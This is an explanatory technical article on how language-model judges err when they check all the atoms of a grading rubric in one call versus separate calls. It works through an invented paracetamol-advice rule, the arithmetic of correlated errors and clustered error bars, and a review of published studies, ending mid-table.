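# Correlated errors when a language-model judge checks every atom of a rule in one call

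## Rules, atoms and the two ways to call the judge

A language-model judge is a language model that grades text, usually the output of another model. Developers use judges to score benchmarks and to supply the reward signal when they train new models. They often give the judge a written rule or a list of requirements to grade against. A single overall grade doesn't show which requirement the text missed, so many evaluators split the rule or list into small yes/no conditions, have the judge check each one, and combine the answers. Each condition is an atom, which papers also call a criterion, a rubric item or a checklist item.

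The judge can check all of a rule's atoms in one call to the model or check each atom in a separate call. A single call costs less, but it puts all the atoms and the judge's earlier verdicts in the same context, so a mistake about one atom could lead to mistakes about others. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and how much separate calls help.

### From a rule to a verdict

Take an invented rule for a health chatbot. A reply about the painkiller paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) must clearly give the daily limit and the gap between doses, warn against doubling up with other products, send people with liver disease to a professional first and explain what to do after an overdose, unless the user is a clinician. Splitting the rule gives five required atoms and one exception:

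1. The reply clearly states that an adult should take no more than 4 grams of paracetamol in 24 hours.
2. The reply clearly states that doses of paracetamol should be at least four hours apart.
3. The reply clearly warns against taking other products that contain paracetamol at the same time.
4. The reply clearly tells people with liver disease to ask a doctor or pharmacist before taking paracetamol.
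5. The reply clearly tells anyone who has taken too much paracetamol to get medical help at once, even if they feel well.
6. The user is a clinician.

Atom 1 contains a figure that the rule itself lacks. This follows common advice to write criteria that a judge can apply without an answer key. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) had experts write such criteria for *GIM*, a reasoning benchmark from Meta. A geometry criterion, for example, states the correct length of a side instead of just asking whether the response calculates it. Patel and colleagues also wanted the criteria to cover the whole of a good answer without overlapping. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) explains that criteria should not overlap because one error should not make a response fail two of them.

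Suppose a user who has run out of ibuprofen asks whether they can take paracetamol for a headache instead. The chatbot answers: "Yes, that's fine. Take one or two 500 mg tablets, leave at least four hours between doses, and have no more than eight tablets in 24 hours. Avoid other products that contain it, such as cold and flu remedies. If you have liver disease, ask a pharmacist first. If you take too many, call a doctor if you start to feel ill."

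A careful reader would answer yes to atoms 1 to 4 (eight tablets of 500 mg make 4 grams). Atom 5 gets a no because the reply tells the user to wait for symptoms. Atom 6 also gets a no because nothing in the question points to a clinician. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines each check as a function that takes the instruction, the response and one criterion, and returns 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it does not.

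Ordinary code can then combine the answers into a pass or fail for the whole rule, called the rule verdict. This rule passes if the answer is yes on all of atoms 1 to 5, or if it is yes on atom 6, so this reply fails. Other rules need other connectives, such as "any of these" or "at least three of these". A rule's logic can still affect the judge even when code combines the answers. Pan and colleagues found that most judges scored lowest on instructions with conditional branches and chained steps, even when checking one criterion at a time. Their likely explanation is that the judge still has to work out which part of the response a criterion refers to.

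Many evaluators compute a score instead of applying strict logic. *AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026), which presents a software library for checklist evaluation, uses the pass rate, the share of questions answered yes. The paracetamol reply has a pass rate of 0.8 on the five required atoms, even though it breaks the rule. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) uses a method between strict logic and the pass rate. It takes the judge's probability that a response meets each criterion and combines these into roughly their minimum, so one badly missed criterion lowers the whole score sharply. The choice of method determines how much an error changes the result. If a judge wrongly says yes to atom 5, the pass rate rises by 0.2, but under strict logic the verdict changes from fail to pass.

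Some judges may also decline to answer. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source grading framework, allows a "cannot assess" verdict and lets the user choose how to count it. Under an "all of" rule, this choice can change the result. If the judge abstains on atom 5, the paracetamol reply passes if the atom is skipped and fails if the abstention counts as a failure.

### One call or six

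In separate judging, the paracetamol reply needs six requests, each containing the general instructions, the user's question, the chatbot's reply and one atom. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a typical format. A system prompt defines the permitted verdicts, a message supplies the criterion, the input and the text to grade, and the judge returns a machine-readable record with its verdict and an explanation. No request contains the verdict on another atom, and the six can run in parallel.

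Joint judging uses one request containing the instructions, the question and the reply, followed by a list of the six atoms. The judge returns six verdicts in one output, with or without an explanation for each. The atoms can be worded exactly as in the separate requests, as they were in Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison.

The difference matters because a language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything in the prompt and everything the model has written so far. In a joint call, the verdict on atom 5 can depend on the wording of the other five atoms and on the verdicts and explanations for atoms 1 to 4. If the judge reasons before answering, it can consider all six atoms in any order, and it may not settle the verdicts in the order it prints them. In a separate call, the verdict on atom 5 depends on the instructions, the conversation and atom 5.

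Papers have no common vocabulary for the two designs. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judge models, comes closest to the plain terms.

| Source | Joint judging | Separate judging |
|---|---|---|
| *PRIMEAPE* | joint calls | separate calls |
| Pan and colleagues | checklist-level | rubric-level |
| Rao and Callison-Burch, *Decision Models* | whole-rubric, holistic | per-criterion |
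| Zhou and Tan | batch mode | item mode |

Two of these names, "rubric-level" and "holistic", can mislead. Pan and colleagues call a single atom a "rubric", so "rubric-level" means judging each atom separately. Rao and Callison-Burch use "rubric" for the full list, so "whole-rubric" means judging all the atoms together. "Holistic" is more misleading, because in *Autorubric* it describes a rubric that yields one overall score, while the holistic judge in *Decision Models* still returns one verdict per criterion.

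### Halo, anchoring, interference and shared misreading

In a halo effect, the judge's overall impression of a response, or the response's success on one atom, biases the verdicts on other atoms in the same direction. The paracetamol reply is calm, orderly and mostly right, so a judge influenced by the halo effect also answers yes on atom 5. The reply then passes despite its dangerous overdose advice.

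The term comes from research on human raters. Thorndike (1920) found that the correlations between supposedly separate traits in ratings by military officers were "too high and too even". For one set of three raters, physique correlated on average .31 with intelligence and .39 with leadership. *Ubiquitous Halo* (Cooper, 1981) uses "illusory halo" to mean the part of such a correlation that comes from the rater rather than the people being rated.

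A halo effect can be weak or strong, a distinction that *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) takes from the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson. A weak halo affects only how a rater reads ambiguous evidence. Atom 5 would be an example, since "call a doctor" partly resembles the required advice. A strong halo changes verdicts even when the rater has enough information to judge the point on its own. For example, it would lead a judge to say yes to atom 2 for an otherwise excellent reply that never mentioned a gap between doses.

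Anchoring occurs when a verdict or explanation that the judge wrote earlier in the call pulls later verdicts towards it. Suppose the judge wrongly answers no on atom 1 and explains that the reply counts tablets and is vague about amounts. With that explanation in its context, it answers no on atom 2 as well, even though the reply plainly includes "four hours". These errors count against a good response, whereas the halo favoured it. Explanations probably cause more anchoring than bare verdicts do, because by atom 5 the judge has four of them in its context.

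Interference, the broadest of these terms, is any change in an atom's verdict, in either direction, that results from which other atoms share the call or from their order. A judge that sees atom 1 alone might accept eight tablets as 4 grams. If the call also includes atom 2, where the reply matches the required figure exactly, the same judge might decide that atom 1 requires an exact figure too, and answer no. Something similar happens when people fill in rating forms. Saal and colleagues cite a 1949 finding, called proximity error, that the correlation between two traits varied with the distance between them on the form.

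Interference can also help. A judge that sees only atom 5 might give credit for "ask a pharmacist first", which is medical advice of a sort. If atom 4 is also on the list, the judge can match the sentence to that atom and may see more easily that atom 5 requires something else. So a change in verdicts between the two designs doesn't show that the joint verdicts are worse.

A shared misreading is a single mistake in reading the response or the rule that makes several atom verdicts wrong. The chatbot's reply never names paracetamol, so a hasty reader may think of the ibuprofen that the user ran out of. A judge that takes the tablets for ibuprofen would answer no to atoms 1, 2 and 3, all of which name paracetamol. These errors don't cause one another; each follows from the same mistake about what "it" and "tablets" refer to.

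### Three sources of correlated errors

All of this can produce error correlation, which means that the judge gets two atoms of the same response wrong more often than it would if the errors were independent. If the judge errs on atom 1 in 10% of responses and on atom 2 in 10%, independent errors would occur together in about 1% of responses. A judge that gets both atoms wrong in 5% of responses has correlated errors.

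One source of correlated errors is the shared call, where other atoms and earlier verdicts are in the judge's context and influence what it writes next. Any such influence is called interference. Anchoring happens only this way, and a halo effect, where success on one atom makes the judge more favorable on the next, can happen this way too. Separate calls remove this source because the other atoms and verdicts are no longer in the context.

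But the same model still reads the same response in each call. If it tends to mistake the tablets for ibuprofen, it will have the same tendency in the next call. The halo from a fluent reply can also survive the split, because the judge reads the whole reply even when it has only one atom to check. In a spot check for *Decision Models*, Rao and Callison-Burch had the judge GPT-5.6 Luna grade 82 pairs of a response and a criterion twice, and it gave the same verdict on 71. The sample is small, and the check repeats one criterion, whereas error correlation concerns two. Still, it suggests that a second call to the same model is far from an independent judgment.

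Ambiguous wording is the remaining source. The invented rule contains the word "clearly", and whoever split it copied the word into all five required atoms. The word leaves open whether a limit in the middle of a paragraph counts. A judge that interprets "clearly" as requiring a separate warning will answer no to atoms 1 to 4, whether it checks the atoms in one call or six. The remedy is to edit the wording. Patel and colleagues tried their criteria on several judge models and rewrote those that repeatedly drew low confidence. That should catch wording that makes a judge uncertain, but it would miss an ambiguity that the judge resolves the wrong way with full confidence.

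Correlation between atoms is easy to confuse with correlation between judges. Errors are correlated between atoms when a judge that gets atom 1 wrong is more likely to get atom 2 wrong on the same response. They are correlated between judges when one judge's mistake on atom 1 means another judge is more likely to have made the same mistake. *From Structure to Validity* measures the agreement between judges on the same criterion and response. It also measures how similar two criteria's scores are across many responses, and treats similarity as a sign that the criteria are redundant. Both measures compare scores with each other rather than with correct answers, so they show how verdicts are related but not whether errors are correlated.

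The best-known figures on correlated errors compare different judges on the same case. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the most confident errors that Jev, a classifier-like model that returns probabilities instead of text, made on criteria with graded levels. Three language-model judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. This suggests that a panel of different judges is unlikely to outvote such a mistake. It doesn't show whether one judge's errors on two atoms of the same rule are correlated, which is the correlation that splitting the calls could reduce.

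### Three positions

One view is that each atom should have its own call, because the other atoms and verdicts in a shared context bias each verdict. Another is that a single call is good enough and much cheaper, with little or no loss of accuracy when the judge sees the whole checklist. A third is that the errors that matter come from how the model reads the response and the rule, so they occur with either design.

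## What correlated errors do to the verdict on a rule

When code combines the verdicts on a rule's atoms, correlated errors can change how reliable the result is. This effect partly determines how much it matters whether the judge checks the atoms in one call or several, and much of it can be worked out with arithmetic. The same correlation that makes an "all of" rule more reliable can make a vote among atoms that restate one condition much less reliable.

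The arithmetic assumes that code, not the judge, applies the rule's logic. *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested this step on rules with three to five conditions. On a task with four conditions, the score was 88.9% when a symbolic reasoner combined the model's answers and 80.4% when the model combined them itself. In *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition*, Junias and Pacheco (2026) used an optimization program to combine a model's judgments on pairs of atoms. On one benchmark, their score on "neither A nor B" options rose from 13.9 to 76.8 out of 100. They also changed how the model judged each atom, so the program doesn't account for the whole gain.

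### Five atoms, each wrong 10% of the time

The paracetamol rule has five required atoms. If the judge is right about each atom on 90% of responses and its errors are independent, it is right about all five on 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of responses. The share of responses on which every atom verdict is right is called exact match.

Without independence, the share can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9:

- **Upper limit.** All five verdicts can't be right more often than any one of them is, so the share is at most 0.9. The judge reaches this limit if all its errors fall on the same 10% of responses.
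- **Lower limit.** The share of responses with at least one error can't exceed the sum of the five error rates, which is 0.5. So all five verdicts are right on at least half of the responses. The judge reaches this limit if no response has more than one error.

For n atoms, each with error rate e, exact match lies between 1 − ne (or zero, if that is negative) and 1 − e. The judge averages ne errors per response at both limits, but the errors are spread over as many responses as possible at the lower limit and concentrated in as few as possible at the upper limit.

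The verdict on a rule can be correct without an exact match on its atoms. If a reply meets all five atoms, an "all of" rule needs five correct verdicts, so with independent errors it wrongly fails 41% of such replies. If a reply breaks three atoms, the judge can wrongly pass two of them and the code still correctly fails the reply.

### A shared misreading

Suppose that the judge misreads 8% of responses, for example by mistaking paracetamol tablets for ibuprofen, and gets each atom wrong with probability 0.8 on those responses. To keep the overall error rate per atom at 10%, its error rate q on the other 92% must satisfy 0.08 × 0.8 + 0.92 × q = 0.10, which gives q of about 3.9%. Errors on different atoms are independent within each group of responses.

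The judge now gets both atoms in a given pair wrong on 5.3% of responses, compared with 1% under independence. The correlation between the two errors is 0.47. All five verdicts are right with probability 0.08 × 0.2⁵ + 0.92 × 0.961⁵, or about 75%. So the misreading raises exact match from 59% to 75% without changing atom accuracy.

Suppose the five atoms are redundant, with five wordings of the same condition, and code takes a majority vote. The vote is wrong when at least three verdicts are wrong. This happens on 0.9% of responses if errors are independent, but on 7.6% with the shared misreading, because a misread response usually produces three or more errors at once. A single atom would be wrong on 10% of responses, so the extra atoms reduce the error rate only a little when the misreading is shared.

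Between "all of" and "any of" lie the rules that require at least k of the five atoms. For a reply that meets all five, the chance of a wrong fail is:

| Yes verdicts needed to pass | Independent errors | Shared misreading |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 ("all of") | 41.0% | 24.6% |
| 4 of 5 | 8.1% | 9.2% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.05% | 5.9% |
| 1 of 5 ("any of") | 0.001% | 2.6% |

A misreading concentrates many errors in a few responses. This improves verdicts on a rule when a single error can make the verdict wrong, because more responses have no errors. It worsens verdicts when several errors are needed, because independent errors rarely occur together in one response. In this model, correlation goes from helping to hurting when the rule is relaxed from five of five atoms to four of five.

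The same result holds in reliability engineering. A series system works only if every component works, and a parallel system works if at least one does. Huseby and Dahl prove in *Association and bounds for the system reliability* that wrongly assuming independence leads to underestimating the reliability of a series system and overestimating that of a parallel one. For a mixed system, the estimate can be too high or too low.

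Their proof requires a strong form of positive dependence called association. Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, call variables associated if any two functions of them that never fall as the variables rise have a covariance of at least zero. A correlation of zero or more guarantees association for two yes/no variables, but not for three or more. The errors in the misreading model are associated because each depends on whether the judge misread the response and on chance specific to that atom, and a misreading makes each error more likely.

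Correlated errors also make a unanimous verdict weaker evidence. With five redundant atoms and independent errors, a unanimous verdict is wrong about once in 59,000 times. In the misreading model, it is wrong 3.4% of the time. Real rubrics do contain overlapping atoms. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) measured the dependence that remained between criterion verdicts, rather than between errors, after accounting for response quality. Among the pairs with the most similar wording, the share with leftover redundancy was 3.4 to 11.9 percentage points above the chance rate.

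A rule's logic also affects scores when the judge makes no mistakes. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) split bundled criteria in medical benchmarks into equally weighted parts and regraded the same responses. On a benchmark of clinician chats, splitting "at least one of" criteria lowered scores and splitting "all of" criteria raised them, because a response could now earn partial credit. The ranking of the six models stayed the same.

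### A halo around one failed atom

The paracetamol reply meets atoms 1 to 4 and fails atom 5, the overdose advice. Setting aside the clinician exception for now, the reply passes an "all of" rule only when the judge gets atom 5 wrong and the other four right. If the judge has a 10% chance of error on each atom and the errors are independent, the probability of this is 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or 6.6%.

Correlation alone can't raise the false pass rate much. Every false pass requires an error on atom 5, so as long as that error rate stays at 10%, the false pass rate can't exceed 10%. The shared misreading lowers it to 3.1%, because a judge that misreads the reply usually gets some of the met atoms wrong too, so the reply still fails.

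A halo makes false passes more common by changing the error rates themselves. Suppose it raises the judge's error rate on the unmet atom to 30% and lowers it to 5% on each of the four met atoms. The average is still (0.30 + 4 × 0.05) / 5 = 10%, so atom accuracy is still 90%. But the false pass rate is now 0.3 × 0.95⁴, or 24%, nearly four times the 6.6% expected with a 10% error rate on every atom.

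This doesn't show up in the usual summary figures. The reply's true pass rate is 0.80. The judge's mean reported pass rate is 0.74 with a 10% error rate on every atom and 0.82 with the halo, which is closer to the true rate. A developer who tracks atom accuracy and mean pass rate would see no change in accuracy and an improvement in the pass rate.

Rule-level accuracy can rise even when the judge passes more bad replies. If the halo also cuts the atom error rate to 5% on replies that meet all five atoms, the share of those replies that wrongly fail drops from 41% to 23%. In a pool where 90% of replies meet every atom and 10% fail one, the share of correct rule verdicts rises from 62% to 77%, partly because the halo leaves fewer atom errors in the pool. The false pass rate on the bad replies still rises from 6.6% to 24%. That is probably a bad trade for a rule about overdose advice, so evaluators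 should report false passes and false fails separately.

Looking for positively correlated errors might not reveal the halo either. Suppose that half of the replies that fail only atom 5 trigger the halo, and that the judge has a 10% error rate on every atom for the other half. Across all these replies, errors on atom 5 and on any met atom have a slightly negative correlation, about −0.02, because the halo raises the error rate on atom 5 and lowers it on the met atoms. The size of the halo in real judges has to be measured, which is difficult because good replies really do meet many atoms at once.

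### An exception atom

The clinician exception, atom 6, gives a bad reply a second way to pass. If the user isn't a clinician and the judge has an independent 10% chance of error on each of the six atoms, the false pass rate is 1 − (1 − 0.066) × (1 − 0.1), or 15.9%, up from 6.6% without the exception.

The false pass rate can't fall below 10% under any pattern of correlation, because a wrong yes on atom 6 passes the reply whatever the other verdicts are. If the shared misreading affects all six atoms, the rate is 13.0%. If the halo affects atoms 1 to 5 and the error rate on atom 6 is 10%, it is 32.0%. A halo from the reply is less likely to affect atom 6, because that atom concerns the user, but if it also raised the error rate on atom 6 to 30%, the false pass rate would reach 47%.

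Errors in the other direction do less harm. When the user is a clinician, the same reply should pass. It fails only if the judge misses the exception and the other atoms don't pass the reply on their own, which happens 9.3% of the time with independent errors.

Exceptions are usually rare, so a yes verdict on one is harder to trust. If 2% of users are clinicians and the judge misclassifies 10% of clinicians and 10% of everyone else, then 84% of its yes verdicts on atom 6 are wrong. An evaluator with money for only one extra check should probably use it on the exception.

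### The effective number of atoms

A standard formula from survey statistics summarizes how much correlation reduces the information in a set of verdicts. Let n atoms have the same error rate e, and let r be the average correlation between the errors on two atoms of the same response. The share of the n verdicts that are wrong then has variance

e(1 − e)/n × [1 + (n − 1)r].

If a judge errs on each of n atoms with probability e, and any two errors have correlation r, the variance of the number of errors is the sum of n variances, each e(1 − e), and n(n − 1) covariances, each re(1 − e). Dividing by n² gives the variance of the share of atoms judged wrongly, which is (e(1 − e)/n)[1 + (n − 1)r]. When r = 0, the factor in square brackets is 1, and the variance is the same as for independent errors. When r = 1, the factor is n, and the share varies as much with five atoms as with one.

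Dividing n by the factor gives the effective number of atoms, n/[1 + (n − 1)r]. In the misreading model, r is 0.47 and the factor is 2.9, so five atoms give as much information about the judge's error rate as 1.7 independent ones. More atoms would add little information, because the effective number never exceeds 1/r, which is 2.1 in this model.

Researchers have mostly applied the formula to panels of judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models classify the relation between the two sentences in each pair. The average error correlation between models was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with the roughly 94% predicted for independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a milder loss in a panel of ten open-weight models, equivalent to 3.5 independent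 judges.

Repeated calls to one model are more like judging each atom separately. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate each item ten times and found, on one benchmark, that the ten ratings were equivalent to between one and two independent ratings. For the model whose ratings were least correlated, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the effective number of independent ratings only from 1.81 to 1.89. Those calls repeated the same question, so errors on different atoms are probably less correlated.

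*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula for the effective number gives the right variance ratio for average errors only if all the error variances are equal. They aren't equal in the halo example, because the judge errs 30% of the time on one atom and 5% on the others.

The correlation r also doesn't determine how often a vote is right. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), a review of voting theory, credits Kaniovski (2010) with the point that the same pairwise correlations can go with very different majority accuracies. Suppose the judge gets either all five atoms right or all five wrong on 47% of responses, and makes independent errors on the rest. The error rate is 10% in both groups. The correlation is again 0.47, but a majority vote is wrong 5.2% of the time instead of 7.6%. To find out how often a rule verdict is wrong, one should count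 wrong rule verdicts instead of deriving the figure from r.

### Why error bars should follow responses

The same factor affects how precisely a test can measure a judge's error rate. Suppose an evaluator checks a judge's verdicts on 200 responses, with five atoms each, and finds that 10% of the 1,000 verdicts are wrong. If the verdicts are treated as independent, the standard error is 0.95 percentage points and the 95% interval is about ±1.9 points. But many of the errors may have come from misreading the same few responses. With the correlation of 0.47, the variance is 2.9 times as large, the interval is about ±3.2 points, and the 1,000 verdicts give only as much precision as about 346 independent ones.

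The remedy is to treat each response as a cluster. Miller's formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) takes the ordinary squared standard error and adds a term for every pair of results in the same cluster. The term is positive when both results lie on the same side of the average, so errors that occur together widen the interval. Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one on a reading test with several questions per passage, but only 1.1 times on another reading test, so an evaluator can't apply one correction everywhere.

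Alternatively, the evaluator can repeatedly resample whole responses at random, keeping each response's atoms together, and recalculate the result each time. Rao and Callison-Burch did this 10,000 times to compute intervals from their 5,003 response-criterion pairs.

Even a weak correlation matters when clusters are large. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, analyzed 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. The correlation between responses to the same prompt was 0.17, but with about 25 responses per prompt, the effective sample size was roughly 1,716. The study's intervals calculated without clustering were about 2.3 times too narrow.

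Miller recommends using paired differences to compare joint and separate judging. The evaluator runs both designs on the same responses, subtracts one result from the other for each verdict, and clusters the differences by response. This usually narrows the confidence interval, because both designs tend to make errors on the same responses. Precision matters because published gaps can be small and differ in direction. Separate calls scored 3.0 points lower in *PRIMEAPE* when judges wrote explanations, while joint calls were less accurate in seven of eight settings in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026).

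### Clustered errors in a real judge

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, measured these quantities for one judge. Classical test theory is the statistics psychologists use to assess exams. The study used 15 science questions, each with a checklist of ten elements. Zhu constructed 210 short answers and chose which elements each would include, so the correct verdicts were known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 then gave a yes or no on all ten elements for each answer. Its output was usable for 180 answers, which covered 13 of the questions.

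The judge got 4.72% of the element verdicts wrong, nearly always by accepting an element that was absent. It accepted 10.4% of absent elements and rejected 0.1% of present ones. With a pass mark of five elements, its pass-or-fail verdict was correct for 92.8% of the answers.

The error rate rose from below 5% on elements to above 7% on decisions. Answers just short of the pass mark partly explain the increase. An answer with four of the ten elements wrongly passes if the judge accepts any of the six absent ones. With independent errors at the measured rate, that would happen about 48% of the time. If errors cluster, the judge makes no errors on more of these answers, as with a strict "all of" rule.

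Zhu obtained the 92.8% figure by comparing the judge's decisions with the correct ones, so it doesn't depend on any assumption about independence. Zhu's main simulations, however, use an artificial judge that gets each element wrong independently. Livingston–Lewis accuracy, one of the exam statistics Zhu examines, also uses a model in which the elements are independent once the answer's true level is known.

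Zhu tested whether the real judge's errors were independent and found that they weren't. The number of errors per answer had a variance of 0.72, compared with the 0.47 expected from independent errors. Uneven difficulty explains about half of the excess. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, and independent errors at each line's own rate would give a variance of 0.59. The rest of the excess comes from errors that occurred together on the same answers. The average correlation between errors on two elements was 0.063, far weaker than in the misreading model, which makes the ten elements worth about 6.4 independent ones.

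The study doesn't show what caused the clustering. All ten verdicts came in one output and Zhu ran no separate calls for comparison, so the clustering could have come from the shared call or from a shared misreading. The judge was wrong on 14.4% of the elements listed first, which have no earlier verdict to follow, and this counts against anchoring on earlier verdicts as the main cause of error. The task was easy because present elements appeared in the answers word for word, and Zhu expects a higher error rate on realistic rubrics.

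Zhu also shows that KR-20, a common reliability statistic, can't replace correct labels. KR-20 measures how consistently the elements of a test rank the answers, and it was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. Independent errors at the judge's rates would have lowered it to about 0.47, but errors that occur together on an answer can raise it, and here the two effects nearly canceled. An evaluator who looked only at the judge's verdicts would have missed both the errors and their clustering.

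Because all the answers to a question share a checklist, Zhu clustered the error bars by question instead of by answer. This gave a 95% interval of 2.6% to 6.9% for the element error rate. Even that interval may be too narrow, because there are only 13 questions to cluster by. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters. It warns that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests designed to have a 5% false alarm rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the standard formulas for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. The 30 answers without usable output are a larger source of doubt, because counting them as wrong decisions would lower the judge's accuracy at the pass mark from 92.8% to 79.5%.

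## The case for a separate call for each atom

Zhu's study could not show whether the shared call caused the errors to cluster. Separate calls eliminate that possible cause. Evaluators who favor them hold that a verdict should depend only on the response and the atom, and they regard anything else in the judge's context as contamination. For the paracetamol reply, the verdict on atom 5, the overdose atom, should be the same whether the judge sees it alone, with the rule's other five atoms, or in a list with atoms about tax returns.

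### Why some evaluators separate the calls

Rao and Callison-Burch built this view into *Autorubric*. The software makes one call for each combination of judge and atom, so three judges and six atoms take 18 calls. They argue that scoring atoms independently lowers the risk that the judge will confuse criteria or that a halo effect will sway its verdicts, lets an evaluator measure how reliable the verdicts on each atom are, and shows a developer which requirements a system fails. In one demonstration, a language model used this kind of feedback to rewrite another model's instructions for reviewing scientific papers, and the average score of the reviews rose from 0.47 to 0.85.

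Only the first reason requires separate calls. A joint call also returns a verdict on each atom, so an evaluator can use it to measure reliability and collect feedback. Rao and Callison-Burch rely on earlier papers for the first reason. Their own configuration tests vary the example verdicts in the prompt, the order of the answer options and the number of judges, but not the number of atoms per call.

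Separate calls are also common practice on benchmarks with long checklists. In the HealthBench benchmark, each medical conversation has its own checklist of 2 to 32 atoms, with an average of 11.5. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), from a team at Peking University and Tencent, describes one call per atom as the default for such checklists.

Both papers cite *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) in support, but Lee and colleagues used joint calls. They broke broad qualities such as fluency into yes/no questions and had the judge answer several related questions in each prompt. In pilot experiments they saw no noticeable difference between asking one question at a time and asking several, so they chose to ask several, which was cheaper. Their results support splitting a vague quality into atoms, but not giving each atom its own call.

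### Where the advice came from

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) gave an early and explicit version of this advice in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*. They had GPT-4 score news summaries from 1 to 10 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, in that order and in one output. GPT-4's coherence and consistency scores correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts. They concluded that each score anchored the next, and advised evaluators to "predict only one attribute per generation".

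That correlation is weak evidence of anchoring, because the comparison is with human raters and not with separate calls. GPT-4 could have based both scores on one overall impression of the summary, which it might also form in separate calls. In a more informative second experiment, they asked GPT-3.5-Turbo for the same four scores but changed the position of coherence. The rank correlation between its coherence scores and the experts' was 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.391 when it came second, 0.359 third and 0.368 fourth. The decline is small and uneven, but it suggests that earlier scores make later ones slightly worse.

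Stureborg and colleagues then tested their full set of recommendations on another dataset and beat an established method on two of its three parts. This is little evidence about separate calls, because that dataset has only one target score per summary.

*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) supports the worry that judges mix up criteria, but it found this confusion even when GPT-3.5 was asked about one quality at a time. Anchoring can't explain that. The model's scores on different qualities were mostly more correlated than human scores were. The researchers also damaged texts in 18 ways, each aimed at a particular quality. Spelling mistakes lowered the grammar score by 3.65 points on average, as they should, but they also lowered the coherence score by 1.16. Telling GPT-3.5 to rely only on the given criterion helped slightly and inconsistently.

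The concern then spread to general guidance. *MEQA* (2025), a framework for assessing question-and-answer benchmarks, gives a low score to benchmarks that ask for several judgments in one output without considering how earlier judgments might affect later ones. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) describe mixing qualities such as fluency and relevance as a problem of discriminant validity, which requires measures of different things to be distinguishable.

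In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested whether joint scoring caused the failures they found. On Arena-Hard Auto, a chatbot benchmark, judges scored five criteria in one pass, and the rank correlations between most pairs of criteria exceeded 0.93. When judges scored the criteria one at a time, the raw scores changed dramatically but the ranking of the chatbots stayed the same. They concluded that joint scoring hadn't caused the failures. The stable ranking is reassuring for someone who only wants to rank chatbots, but a pass-or-fail rule depends on the verdicts themselves, so the large change in raw scores is a concern.

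### Anchoring on an earlier score

More recent work shows that even an uninformative earlier score can shift a judgment. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In some calls, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a "prior score", which was a random number below the acceptance mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower grades in those calls. Claude Sonnet 4.5's grades fell by 0.71 points on average, and the share of its grades that reached the acceptance mark fell by 22 percentage points.

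The effect also appeared when models sorted real company data into categories. When the prompt included a wrong earlier label, the judge switched to that label in about 10% of the cases it would otherwise have got right. Neither a warning to disregard the earlier result nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the overall effect on grades.

Because the scores were random, this is stronger causal evidence than the correlations from 2024. But the earlier score concerned the same text and the same question, so a judge could reasonably mistake it for another judge's opinion. A "no" on the paracetamol limit is much weaker evidence about the gap between doses. The experiment shows that judges can be anchored, but the size of the effect may be quite different when the earlier verdict is about another atom.

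### A test for interference

The Peking University and Tencent team measured what other atoms do. They started from a condition that an ideal judge would meet:

M(c, R)[r] = M(c, R′)[r].

Here M is the judge, c is the conversation, r is an atom, and R and R′ are any two lists of atoms that include r. The verdict on r must be the same in both lists, and any difference is interference.

The team defined four ways to change the list of atoms while keeping the conversation and the atom being judged fixed. Expansion compares the atom's verdict from a separate call with its verdict from a joint call. Subsetting compares its verdict from a short list with its verdict from a longer list that contains the short one. Reordering changes only the order of the atoms, and noise injection adds atoms written for unrelated conversations. In a joint call, the judge wrote a short analysis and a verdict for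 each atom in turn. A separate call used the same prompt with only one atom in the list.

They tested four open-weight judges on three datasets. HealthBench has yes/no atoms, and they used at most ten per conversation. ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions, has one to eight atoms per answer, each scored from 0 to 4. FLASK, a test of general instruction following, has three atoms per response, each scored from 1 to 5. In the table, agreement is the share of atoms that got the same verdict or score in both designs. Exact match compares joint verdicts with separate ones, not with correct ones.

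| Judge | HealthBench: agreement / exact match | ResearchQA: agreement / exact match | FLASK: agreement / exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9% / 22% | 77.4% / 22% | 72.0% / 41% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% / 34% | 76.8% / 23% | 72.2% / 41% |
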